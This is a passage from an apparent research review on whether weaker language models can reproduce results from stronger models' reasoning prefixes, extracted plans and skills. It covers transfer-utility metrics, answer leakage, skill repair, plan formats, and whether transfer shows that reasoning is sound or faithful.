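A reasoning model, unlike AlphaZero, writes out its reasoning, so an experimenter can cut it off partway and give a weaker model the problem and the text before the cut, called a prefix. The weaker model then continues the reasoning. Nobody has to write a plan, so the result doesn't depend on the skill of an extractor. By moving the cut, the experimenter can also find the point at which the weaker model starts to succeed. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), for example, models completed truncated solutions written by models from their own family and from other families.

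### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues use the term transfer utility for how much a trace helps weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces by having 12 open reasoning models attempt 7,033 problems from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and the LSAT (the American law school admission test). The two main weak agents were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. On their own, both solved between 20% and 27% of each set, which on GPQA is about as good as guessing.

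The researchers cut each correct trace after three sentences, after six, and so on to the end. They presented each prefix to the weak agent as the start of its own reply and let it write up to 1,024 more tokens. If it still gave no answer, they prompted it for one.

Suppose that a trace has m parts, and that f(k) is the share of problems the weak agent gets right after reading the first k parts. The first-order transfer utility is the average of these shares:

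FOTU = (1/m) × [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(m)]

The score is high if the weak agent succeeds early and keeps succeeding as it reads more. It is also high if the strong agent gives away the answer in its first sentence. The second-order score is meant to expose this. For each problem, the researchers find the point x in the trace at which the weak agent first succeeds. If q(x) is the share of first successes at that point, then

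SOTU = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

divided by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the first successes are spread evenly along the trace and 0 if they all come at the same point.

The invented example below has ten problems and traces in five parts.

| How the strong agent writes (invented data) | Problems solved after parts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | First-order score | Second-order score |
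|---|---|---|---|
| Every part helps a little | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Skips key steps and states the answer at the end | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| States the answer at the start | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

The strong agent that gives away the answer has the best first-order score and the worst second-order score. Neither score subtracts what the weak agent can do alone, so the two early successes in the second row could be problems it would have solved without help.

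### Do accurate models write helpful traces?

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least helpful traces. Across all 36 combinations of model and problem set, the correlation between accuracy and the first-order score was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but came eleventh of twelve on the first-order score. But Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate models, came first and third. The results for six of the models on MATH show this mixed pattern.

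| Strong agent | Accuracy | Average trace length (tokens) | First-order score | First-order score without leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93% | 2,164 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

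The correlation is also much weaker within each problem set. The accuracies and scores that Roytburg and colleagues list give about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With only twelve models, chance could easily produce correlations this small. Pooling the sets strengthens the correlation because MATH had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average first-order score, while GPQA had the lowest accuracy and the highest score. The difference in scores may arise simply because a weak agent can guess one in four GPQA answers correctly. The published confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is narrow, but it comes from resampling traces by the same twelve models, so it doesn't show how much the result might change with other models.

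QwQ-32B's low accuracy on MATH may be misleading too. Roytburg and colleagues stopped every model after 8,192 tokens. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, allowed QwQ-32B about 32,000 tokens and measured 97.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. If the shorter limit cut the model off on harder problems, the model would look less accurate than it is. Its transfer score would also come mostly from easier problems, because only correct traces count. Both effects would make the correlation more negative. The safest conclusion is that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its traces help weaker models.

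### Length and leaked answers

Trace length predicts the first-order score better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly because the researchers measured progress as a percentage of the trace, so halfway through an average MATH trace, a weak agent has read about 290 tokens from GPT-OSS-120B but more than 2,200 from OpenReasoning-32B.

Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the first-order score measures anything besides length. They removed the part of the score that length predicts and compared the new ranking with the original. The rankings had a correlation of 0.73 over all the sets together, but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA. On GPQA they also cut traces by percentage of tokens instead of sentences, which gave similar rankings. That check controls for sentence length but not trace length, because half of a long trace is still more text than half of a short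 one. Giving the weak agent the same number of tokens from each strong agent would be a more direct test.

The second-order score correlates with trace length at −0.91, so it is hard to tell what else it measures. One likely reason for the correlation is that three sentences are a tiny fraction of a long trace. When the weak agent can solve a problem almost unaided, its first success is therefore recorded near the start of the trace, which lowers the score.

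The researchers also checked whether partial traces gave away the answer. Strong agents typically first stated the answer 87% to 89% of the way through a correct trace, but they did so in the first half of 16% of MATH traces, 13% of GPQA traces and 10% of LSAT traces. When the researchers excluded prefixes that contained the answer, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on every set, and GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA. Kimi-K2's high rank therefore depended considerably on prefixes that contained the answer, but DeepSeek-R1 is still an accurate model whose traces help weaker ones. Some leakage probably remains, since the detector for MATH missed about a quarter of the answer statements in a hand-labelled sample.

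The rankings do not seem to depend on peculiarities of very small readers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with stronger readers, including Llama-3.3-70B, and the new rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.93 with those from Phi-3-Mini. Model family had some effect, as the four strong agents built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on MATH when the reader was also a Qwen model. The first-order score also predicted how precisely weak monitors flagged faulty traces for mathematics problems, but not for science questions.

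In a separate analysis, the researchers gave weak agents traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The average first-order score fell by 33 points, but the ranking of the strong agents stayed roughly the same. If high scores only reflected how easy a trace's answer was to copy, the ranking should have reversed, because weak agents would have copied more wrong answers from the highest-scoring strong agents. This is some evidence that copying doesn't fully explain the scores. However, some of the "wrong" traces may have been sound reasoning that hit the token limit. QwQ-32B, which failed on 60% of MATH problems, had the most helpful wrong traces on that set.

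### Copying an answer or continuing the reasoning

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues studied what a prefix of a strong agent's reasoning trace contributes to a weaker model. They split each trace from three strong agents into ten parts of roughly equal length. Four weaker reasoning models then read progressively longer prefixes and either answered at once or continued reasoning first.

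With complete traces, the weak agents' accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of the strong agents' on AIME problems and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it was within 4 points. But complete traces usually state the answer, so these results provide little evidence that the weak agents could follow the reasoning.

AIME gives the clearest evidence of how the weak agents used the trace, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to guess and easy for a program to find in a trace. When the weak agents had to answer immediately, they mostly copied the strong agent's answer. In that condition, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the strong agent stated the answer, and all four had almost the same success rate at each cut, although their accuracy without a trace ranged from 16%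 to 46%. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared.

The 88.1% may include problems that the weak agents could already solve alone, so it does not show how often the prefix helped. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined 494 cases in which a weak agent failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that did not yet contain the answer. A judge model sorted these prefixes by the kind of help they gave.

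In 235 cases, the prefix mainly set up an approach. In one problem, players take turns removing one or four tokens. The prefix gave the rule that a position is losing if removing one token and removing four both leave the opponent in a winning position, and a plan to work out which positions are losing. The weak agent still had to find the pattern and count the cases.

In another 234 cases, the prefix mainly supplied intermediate results. For a problem about three numbers that add up to 300, it had already reduced a long condition to

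100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

The other 25 cases were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with the judge on 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so the even split is approximate. Some of the 494 successes may also be due to luck, because each weak agent had a new chance to succeed at every cut. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the majority answer from five attempts.

Results on MMLU-Pro depended more on what the weak agents already knew. Their scores differed before they had read any of the trace, and their ranking changed little until near the end. Even when they had to answer immediately, 64.4% of first successes came before the strong agent stated the answer. Early success here is not good evidence that the prefix helped, because a weak agent may already know the answer or be able to rule out the other options.

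Solving a ZebraLogic puzzle means matching people, objects and other attributes to houses, and a solution counts only if every entry is correct. When the weak agents had to answer at once, 40.1% of first successes came before the complete solution appeared. These early successes are weak evidence of reasoning, because the prefix had already stated an average of 82.8% of the entries at the point of first success. When the weak agents could continue, the average was 37.7%, so they had to work out much more for themselves. Searching only for the complete solution would have missed most of the leakage.

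Copying also affects the agreement between weak agents that Cheng and colleagues used as a stopping signal. On AIME, when four weak agents had to answer at once, 66.9% of their first agreements came after the answer had appeared in the text. When the signal required agreement at two cuts in a row, the figure rose to 91.7%. Stable agreement in this condition therefore mainly shows that the answer is already in the text.

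The difference between answering at once and continuing also appears when a model is given its own partial reasoning. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, gave Qwen3-32B the first 10% of its own traces on 500 MATH problems. On 70% of the problems, at least six of eight continuations reached the correct answer, but the model was right on only 34% when forced to answer at once. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations gave the correct answer of −50, but the forced answer was 50.

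Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems from scratch, so it may have solved them again after reading the prefix. Wang and Zhu instead describe the result as a model knowing the answer before it can say it. Experiments that measure success after a short prefix need a control without the prefix, even when the same model writes and reads it.

### Problems beyond the weak agent's reach

Li and Goyal tested ten models on problems that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started each model's reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace and let the model continue. On mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% on average.

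When each model worked on the problems it found hard, it solved 26.7% of them on average, but 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the correct answer. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give the share of problems solved by reasoning, because the models sometimes rejected a correct answer and then gave a wrong one. With the longest prefixes, for example, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of those prefixes contained the answer. Lucky repeat attempts may also have raised the average.

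Results on programming problems seemed more encouraging, with success rates of up to 47.3% on problems that were hard for all the models tested. Li and Goyal then made the models answer immediately after the prefix. Given 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 66.0% of its problems when it answered immediately and 60.8% when it continued reasoning. The prefix evidently contained most of the reasoning the model needed, and further reasoning may have reduced its accuracy.

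These results seem less favourable than the 494 successes Cheng and colleagues found, but the two studies used different standards. Cheng and colleagues tested problems the weak agent had failed without a prefix, and counted a success if it solved the problem from any cut. Li and Goyal chose problems the model almost never solved, and averaged over four prefix lengths. Both results could be right if prefixes help mainly with problems that are slightly too hard for the weak agent. Another model's style does not seem to be a major obstacle, because models given these prefixes still solved at least 98% of the problems they always solved alone.

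Li and Goyal also tested whether models can recover from unhelpful text. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning with the start of its reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models in this test had solved every time, the average success rate fell to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics benchmark scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

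Interruptions usually did the most harm at the start, before the model had restated the problem. Li and Goyal found that keeping the first paragraph of the original reasoning raised R1-Qwen-32B's success rate after an interruption at the start from 21.0% to 74.5%. An irrelevant prefix, like an irrelevant plan, can therefore harm performance when used as a control, especially if it appears as part of the model's own reasoning.

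*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tests more closely whether a model can find an error in reasoning about the question it was asked, which recovering from reasoning about another question does not require. A 30% prefix of correct reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 50.3% to 70.3%, while a misleading prefix of the same length lowered it to 38.3%. A version of the model trained to continue from failed attempts lost only 6.5 points from misleading prefixes, but gained only 12.1 points from correct ones. Good reasoning may therefore look less useful when tested on a more cautious model than on a trusting one.

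### From prefixes to plans

A prefix contains the early work in full and leaves the rest to the weak agent. An extracted plan usually covers the whole solution but omits the detailed work. In the train problem, a prefix might stop after converting 12.5 metres per second to 45 km/h, so the weak agent would only have to recognise that it should add the runner's speed. A plan might list two steps, finding the relative speed and adding the runner's, but leave the division and conversion to the weak agent. A weak agent that makes arithmetic mistakes may do better with the prefix, while one that loses track of its goal may do better with the plan.

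The transfer utility rankings may not apply to plans. GPT-OSS-120B's traces may be too brief for a very small model to follow but still contain everything a good extractor needs. OpenReasoning-32B's traces may help because they include thousands of tokens of intermediate work, most of which a plan would discard. An experimenter would have to extract plans from each model's traces and test them to find out which model's reasoning produces the best plans.

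The findings about leakage should apply to plans too. A plan for a logic puzzle could state most of the entries without giving the complete solution. Making the weak agent answer immediately after reading the plan would help detect this, but the experimenter would also need to measure how often it can answer correctly without the plan, again immediately. Multiple-choice questions need particular care in both kinds of test, since the weak agent may already know the answer or guess it.

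The 235 cases in which a prefix mainly set up an approach are the best evidence here that plans can work, because a plan is supposed to preserve the approach. The 234 cases that relied on intermediate results suggest that a plan without those results might fail on the same problems, even if it describes the approach accurately.

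## Passing extracted plans and skills to a weaker agent

A written procedure can improve a strong agent's results but worsen a weak agent's. Lan and colleagues found this with skills, which, like extracted plans, describe the stages of a task and leave most of the detailed work to the agent.

### A skill that helps one agent and harms another

The agents edited spreadsheets, answered numerical questions about old US Treasury documents, or analysed data files. For each kind of task, Lan and colleagues took one or two public skills, such as Anthropic's skill for spreadsheets. The skills raised the success rate of the strong agent, which was gpt-5.4 in some settings and Qwen3.5-122B in others. Weak agents attempted the tasks with and without the skills, and in six of eight settings they did worse with the skills. The table also includes a repaired version of each skill, which the researchers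 produced later.

| Weak agent and task | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong agent with original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% |
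| gpt-4.1-mini, data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% |

On 200 spreadsheet tasks, gpt-5.4-mini solved 48.0% without a skill and 39.5% with the original skill, so the skill's transfer gain is (39.5 − 48.0)/(67.5 − 48.0), or −44%. The difference is 17 tasks and could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop for Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 29 of 150 data-analysis tasks without the skill and 11 with it. The experiment didn't test an irrelevant skill of equal length, so the longer prompt may have caused some of the harm.

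The original skills did not come from the strong agent's solutions, so their failure with weak agents is not evidence about how well gpt-5.4 reasons. It does show that a procedure can suit one agent and mislead another.

### Comparing the agents' steps

Lan and colleagues suspected that the skills left out steps, as experts' explanations often do, and that the strong agent was filling them in. To find these steps, they had a language model convert the record of each agent's actions into a list of steps, each with a role (setup, execution, validation, recovery from a failure, output, or other) and a short label for the specific action, such as "write the formula". The model labeled both agents' records together so that the same action got the same label.

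An edit distance then measures how much the two lists differ. The calculation pairs steps from the two lists without changing their order. A pair adds nothing to the total if both the role and the label match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the label matches, and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step also adds 1. The distance is the lowest total for any such pairing, as in this invented example.

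| Strong agent's step | Weak agent's step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: inspect the sheet | Setup: read the instructions | 0.5 |
| Execution: write the formula | Execution: write the formula | 0 |
| Validation: recalculate the sheet | Validation: recalculate the sheet | 0 |
| Validation: read back the edited cells | – | 1 |
| Output: save the file | Output: save the file | 0 |

The distance is 1.5. Dividing by the total number of steps, 5 + 4, gives 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

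A smaller distance does not guarantee better results. With the original spreadsheet skill, gpt-5.4-mini's average distance from the strong agent fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but its success rate also fell. In four of the six settings where the skill hurt performance, the weak agent moved closer to the strong agent's procedure. One reason may be that the distance depends only on roles and labels, so a careless check can count the same as a thorough one.

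### Repairing the skill

The repair method therefore also covers the details of each step. A diagnosing model compares the two agents on up to 20 training tasks that the strong agent solved. It looks for steps that the weak agent omitted, did badly or did in a different order. It also looks for extra steps that failed and for skills that the weak agent should have loaded but did not. Another model edits the skill to close these gaps, and the weak agent tries the tasks again. After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version that works best on 30 separate tasks.

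In one case, an early edit had led gpt-4.1-mini to recalculate spreadsheets after changing them, but the model still didn't check the results properly. In one run it only confirmed that the output file existed, and in another it read back the wrong row. The diagnosing model then wrote a stricter instruction that required the agent to reopen the saved file and check the cells named in the request, several edited rows, and one cell that should not have changed.

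Some repairs corrected bad advice instead of adding a missing step. Under Anthropic's original skill, agents always had to write spreadsheet formulas instead of fixed values, although at least one task explicitly required fixed values. The version repaired for gpt-5.4-mini made the choice depend on the request. A strong agent may have known when to ignore the original rule, while a weak one followed it too literally.

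The repaired skills beat the originals in all eight settings, by 4.7 to 23 points. Much of this improvement only reversed harm the originals had done. Compared with no skill, the repaired versions added 33 points for gpt-4.1-mini on spreadsheets but less than 9 points in every other setting. The comparison with the strong agent was not always essential. EvoSkill, an earlier method that learns only from the weak agent's failures, raised gpt-5.4-mini to 50.0% on spreadsheets, close to the 51.5% from the full repair. The strong agent's example seems to have mattered more for gpt-4.1-mini, which reached only 36.5% with EvoSkill, compared with 48.5% with the full repair.

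The repairs also helped the strong agent. Its success rate on spreadsheets rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skill repaired for gpt-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one repaired for gpt-5.4-mini. The 81.3% may be an average over several runs, since a single run on 200 tasks cannot produce it. Lan and colleagues think the strong agent had been performing the unstated steps inconsistently. The repaired skills may also contain facts about this kind of spreadsheet task that the strong agent lacked.

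In either case, the repair produced a better procedure, not just a more readable version of the old one, but it did not bring gpt-5.4-mini any closer to the strong agent. The gap between them was 11 points with no skill, 28 with the original skill and about 30 with the repaired one. An evaluator who measured the strong agent only with the original skill would miss this, because the repair also raised the strong agent's score.

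The repaired skill also helped on another kind of table task, in which agents answered 250 questions by writing into a spreadsheet cell. It raised gpt-4.1-mini's score from 44.4% to 69.2%, but gpt-5.4-mini's only from 75.6% to 77.6%, or five questions.

### A missing step or a missing ability

A plan can fail because it omits a step the weak agent needs, or because the agent cannot carry out a step the plan includes. Only the omission is a fault of the plan. Suppose a weak agent has a plan for the train problem and answers 27.5 km/h because it added 15 to 12.5 without converting the units. If adding "multiply metres per second by 3.6" to the plan fixes the mistake, the plan had omitted a step the agent needed. If the agent then multiplies 12.5 by 3.6 incorrectly, it cannot carry out the step, and rewording the plan is unlikely to help much.

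Repairing a plan can therefore help diagnose why it failed. Lan and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions can fix most failures caused by missing steps, but that those caused by missing ability are hard to fix. Even with the repaired skill, Qwen3.5-2B solved only 22% of the data-analysis tasks, while the strong agent solved 74% with the original. Most of that gap probably reflects missing ability, although a failed repair cannot prove this because a better repair might have succeeded.

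Both kinds of failure appear in *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes skills from a model's successful and failed attempts. On simulated household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B often started well but forgot a necessary step, such as turning on a lamp before examining an object, which a skill can include. On programming problems, Qwen-2.5-7B often chose the wrong kind of algorithm, such as trying every possibility when the problem required a mathematical shortcut. This is harder to fix because a general skill cannot supply the right idea for every new problem.

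A plan for a specific problem could supply that idea by naming the algorithm. So whether a failure counts as an omission or an inability depends on how much detail the evaluator is willing to add.

### Skills drawn from an agent's own experience

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent skills extracted from its own past attempts. The results therefore show how well models write and use skills, but not whether a strong agent's reasoning transfers to a weak one.

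The extractor read each attempt separately and noted up to three patterns that led to success or failure. It merged these notes in groups of ten until a single set remained, then turned that set into a skill of at most 3,000 characters. The instructions prohibited task-specific details such as file names and error messages.

Huang and colleagues tested 150 combinations of five extractors, six receiving agents and five kinds of task. The extracted skill lowered the agent's success rate in 25% of them. Harm was most common on simulated household tasks, at 47%, and least common on spreadsheets and software repairs, at 13% each. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since only 2 of the 14 on household tasks were larger than 3 percentage points.

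Whether a skill helped or harmed the agent could depend on which model extracted it. On web-search questions, a skill that GPT-5.4 wrote from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts raised that agent's success rate by 10.7 points, while a skill that Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote from the same attempts lowered it by 5.7 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro had answered more of these questions unaided than any other model, yet its skills were the least helpful on average. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4's skills were the least helpful on average.

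Reading a skill is also a poor way to judge whether it will help. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would produce better results. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, about as often as guessing would. When the skills' effects differed by at least 5 points, it usually preferred the worse skill, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8% when the researchers gave it three criteria: whether a skill explains why agents fail, gives specific actions, and forbids particular harmful ones. This figure may be too high, because they had derived the criteria from some of the larger differences in the same experiment. Giving the criteria to the extractors was a better test, and it improved the skills in all nine settings tried, by 1.55 points on average. Asking the extractors instead for qualities such as clarity, completeness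 and conciseness lowered the average by 0.59 points.

A skill can also hurt an agent's performance when the agent understands and follows it. Without a skill, Qwen3.5-9B tended to edit spreadsheets with simple methods that sometimes damaged their layout. Some skills led it to inspect each workbook and edit it in place, which preserved the layout but gave the agent more chances to make mistakes. The advice was reasonable, but the agent could not carry it out reliably. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that the agent had not understood the skill.

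### Skills drawn from another model's attempts

A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to testing the strong agent's own work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. All six agents then tried both skills. The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts raised every agent's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts had mixed effects and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

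The same extractor wrote both skills, so the difference probably came from the quality of the attempts. This is some evidence that a plan's success can reflect the quality of the work it was extracted from. But with only one skill from each source, an unusually good or bad summary could also explain the result.

Ma and colleagues tested transfer between models on a larger scale with SkillGen, which compares each failed attempt with the most similar successful one and turns the differences into a skill. SkillGen then runs the same problems with and without the skill, counts the failures it fixes and the successes it breaks, and rejects the skill if its net benefit is too small. When a model received a skill drawn from its own attempts, its performance declined in only 5 of 80 comparisons on new test problems.

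Harm was more common when the researchers gave the skills to other models. In 120 comparisons across six models and four sets of tasks, the skill improved the success rate by more than 5 points in 42% of cases and lowered it in 30%. The other 28% were smaller improvements or no change. Rejected skills counted as no change, so a skill that was in use probably did harm more than 30% of the time. The two experiments used different test problems, but the contrast suggests that a skill that works for one model needs testing again on each new model.

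Stronger models were not always better sources of skills. On household tasks, skills extracted from attempts by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, transferred best on average. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all the skills, so Qwen-2.5-7B's writing cannot explain the result. Its attempts may have contained more of the mistakes that other models also make. In that case, a source would score better on transfer for making instructive mistakes as well as for reasoning well.

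Useful skills can come from sources other than a stronger agent's solutions. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) built skills mainly from documentation, code repositories and web pages, and refined them using tests it wrote itself. These skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% on a varied set of tasks. An extractor that can look up information may therefore add useful content of its own, just as a stronger extractor can.

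### Plans for GPU code and the same-family advantage

The code-generation experiment in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* used plans for specific graphics-processor programs instead of general skills. Every planning model worked from the same fixed set of programs, written by a separate model. The planner read reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures how a program performs, and then wrote a plan. A weak model had up to five attempts to write the improved code from that plan.

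The strong models' plans raised the weak models' success rates, but usually not to the strong models' own level. The weak model's own plan is a demanding control because both plans address the same program and use the same reports. But the strong model wrote its plan before anyone had a solution, so the result shows that weak models can use a strong model's proposals, which is slightly different from using a summary of reasoning that has already succeeded.

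The gains were larger when both models came from the same family, as when DeepSeek-R1 wrote plans for DeepSeek-V3.2. The earlier rankings of reasoning traces also showed a modest same-family advantage. But the CUDA study covered only two families, so other differences between the models could have contributed.

Results from web agents show that any such advantage is not universal. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) had models carry out tasks on websites using plans written by themselves or by other models. When the plans were numbered steps, each of the three models tested did worse with its own plans than with those of either other model. A plan's quality can evidently matter more than how closely its writer and reader are related.

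### The format of the plan

Zambrano and colleagues also compared four plan formats: numbered steps, a checklist of requirements, a narrative, and pseudocode, which is instructions written like a computer program. They used 158 tasks that five models had failed in 25 attempts without a separate plan. For each task, a planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the opening web page, and wrote its plan before the other model acted. The table gives the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved at least once in five attempts.

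| Model that wrote the plan | Numbered steps | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.9% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

Pseudocode was the best format when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its own plans, but by only one task (13 compared with 12). Gemini did better, at 9.5%, when it revised its plan at every step. With plans from the other two models, pseudocode was the worst format. These results do not support a general preference for pseudocode.

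They also do not show how much the plans helped. Across all combinations of planner, reader and format, the agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once, and Zambrano and colleagues attribute these successes to planning. But each task had up to 195 attempts with a plan and only 25 without one, so some of the successes may be due to the extra attempts.

The planners also wrote a new plan for each format, so the content may have changed along with the layout. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of layout by rewriting one finished spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist and ordinary prose, without changing its content. The format had no detectable effect on any of the six models they tested. Changing the extractor made a clear difference for five of them, so at least for these models, the skill's content mattered much more than its format.

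## Does reproducing the result show that the reasoning is sound, faithful or readable?

When a weak agent reproduces a result using a strong agent's plan, an evaluator may conclude that the strong agent's reasoning was sound, that the plan describes how the strong agent really reached the answer, or that people could follow the plan. Each conclusion needs an extra assumption, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these assumptions than for others.

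### Soundness and shared mistakes

The argument from transfer to soundness depends on how readers respond to errors.

1. If the reasoning contained a serious mistake, readers who continued from it would tend to reach different answers.
2. Several readers continue from the same reasoning and reach the same answer.
3. So the reasoning probably contains no serious mistake.

The weak point is the assumption that mistakes make readers disagree. Vague reasoning does, but a clear mistake can lead them all to the same wrong answer. For example, every reader who carefully follows the altered train plan described earlier, which subtracts the runner's speed, will answer 30 km/h.

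This happened in the experiment by Pal and colleagues described earlier, in which five models answered 100 medical questions from the MedCalc-Bench benchmark. Sharing reasoning with the stated answers removed raised agreement between pairs of models from 25% to as much as 66%. But the five models' average accuracy never exceeded about 40%, whichever reasoning they were given, so both models in a pair can have been right at most about 40% of the time. When agreement reached 66%, pairs must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

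Some of these answers may have been right, because the benchmark's answer key contained errors. Pal and colleagues repeated the analysis on a corrected version and found the same pattern of agreement. This doesn't show how many of the shared answers were wrong, because agreement between models does not depend on the answer key.

A defender of the test can reply that the experimenter should measure accuracy instead of agreement, and the accuracies that Pal and colleagues list support this. The table shows how accurate the other four models were with and without each model's reasoning, again with stated answers removed.

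| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Other four models with no reasoning | Other four models with its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43% | 25.5% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 41% | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 27.8% | 36.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 24% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 14% | 34.3% | 25.8% |

Reasoning from the three more accurate models improved the others' accuracy, while reasoning from the two less accurate ones reduced it. This is modest evidence, from only five models, that accuracy after transfer can distinguish good sources of reasoning from bad ones. The results also show that a capable model can readily follow poor reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with no reasoning and only 24% with Nemotron's.

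Accuracy is much less informative about a single piece of reasoning. DAPO-Qwen-32B answered 34 of the 100 questions correctly with Nemotron's reasoning, although Nemotron itself had answered only 14 correctly. So on at least 20 questions, DAPO-Qwen-32B answered correctly after being given reasoning that had led Nemotron to a wrong answer. It may have corrected a slip in otherwise good reasoning, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem itself. It did slightly better when given no reasoning (38%), which shows that Nemotron's reasoning did not help overall, but this control cannot show which individual successes came from sound reasoning.

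Training can also raise agreement without making reasoning more useful, as described earlier for a small DeepSeek model. The table compares that result with the result for a second model that Pal and colleagues trained in the same way. The readers are the five models from the main experiment.

| Trained model | Its own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% to 18% | 30% to 29% | 11% to 39% |
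| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% to 45% | 25% to 44% | 25% to 46% |

With the trained DeepSeek model's reasoning, the readers were about as accurate as they had been on average with no reasoning in the main experiment (29%). With the Llama model's reasoning, they became much more accurate and more consistent. Agreement rose in both cases, so someone without an answer key could not have known that only the Llama model's reasoning had become more useful.

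### Why a plan written afterwards can transfer

Suppose one strong agent solves the train problem by finding the relative speed and adding the runner's speed. Another remembers the answer from training and then writes an explanation. If both produce the same plan, a weak agent will do equally well with either, because it sees only the plan and the problem. Transfer therefore cannot distinguish a faithful plan from one written after the fact, even with more readers or better controls for leaked answers.

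The case for inferring that a plan is faithful is strongest when the strong agent could not have found the answer without written reasoning. The reasoning must then have contributed to the answer, and a plan that captures its main ideas is more likely to describe how the agent solved the problem. But the weak agent's success is not evidence that the strong agent needed its reasoning. Showing that requires an experiment on the strong agent, such as making it answer immediately.

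The two tests by Yu and colleagues described earlier separate a trace's effect on its author's answer from its usefulness to a reader. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the score for the test that cuts traces short. If p(k) is the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to stop after k tokens, and T is the length of the trace, then

CIR = (1/T) × [D(p(1), p(T)) + D(p(2), p(T)) + … + D(p(T), p(T))]

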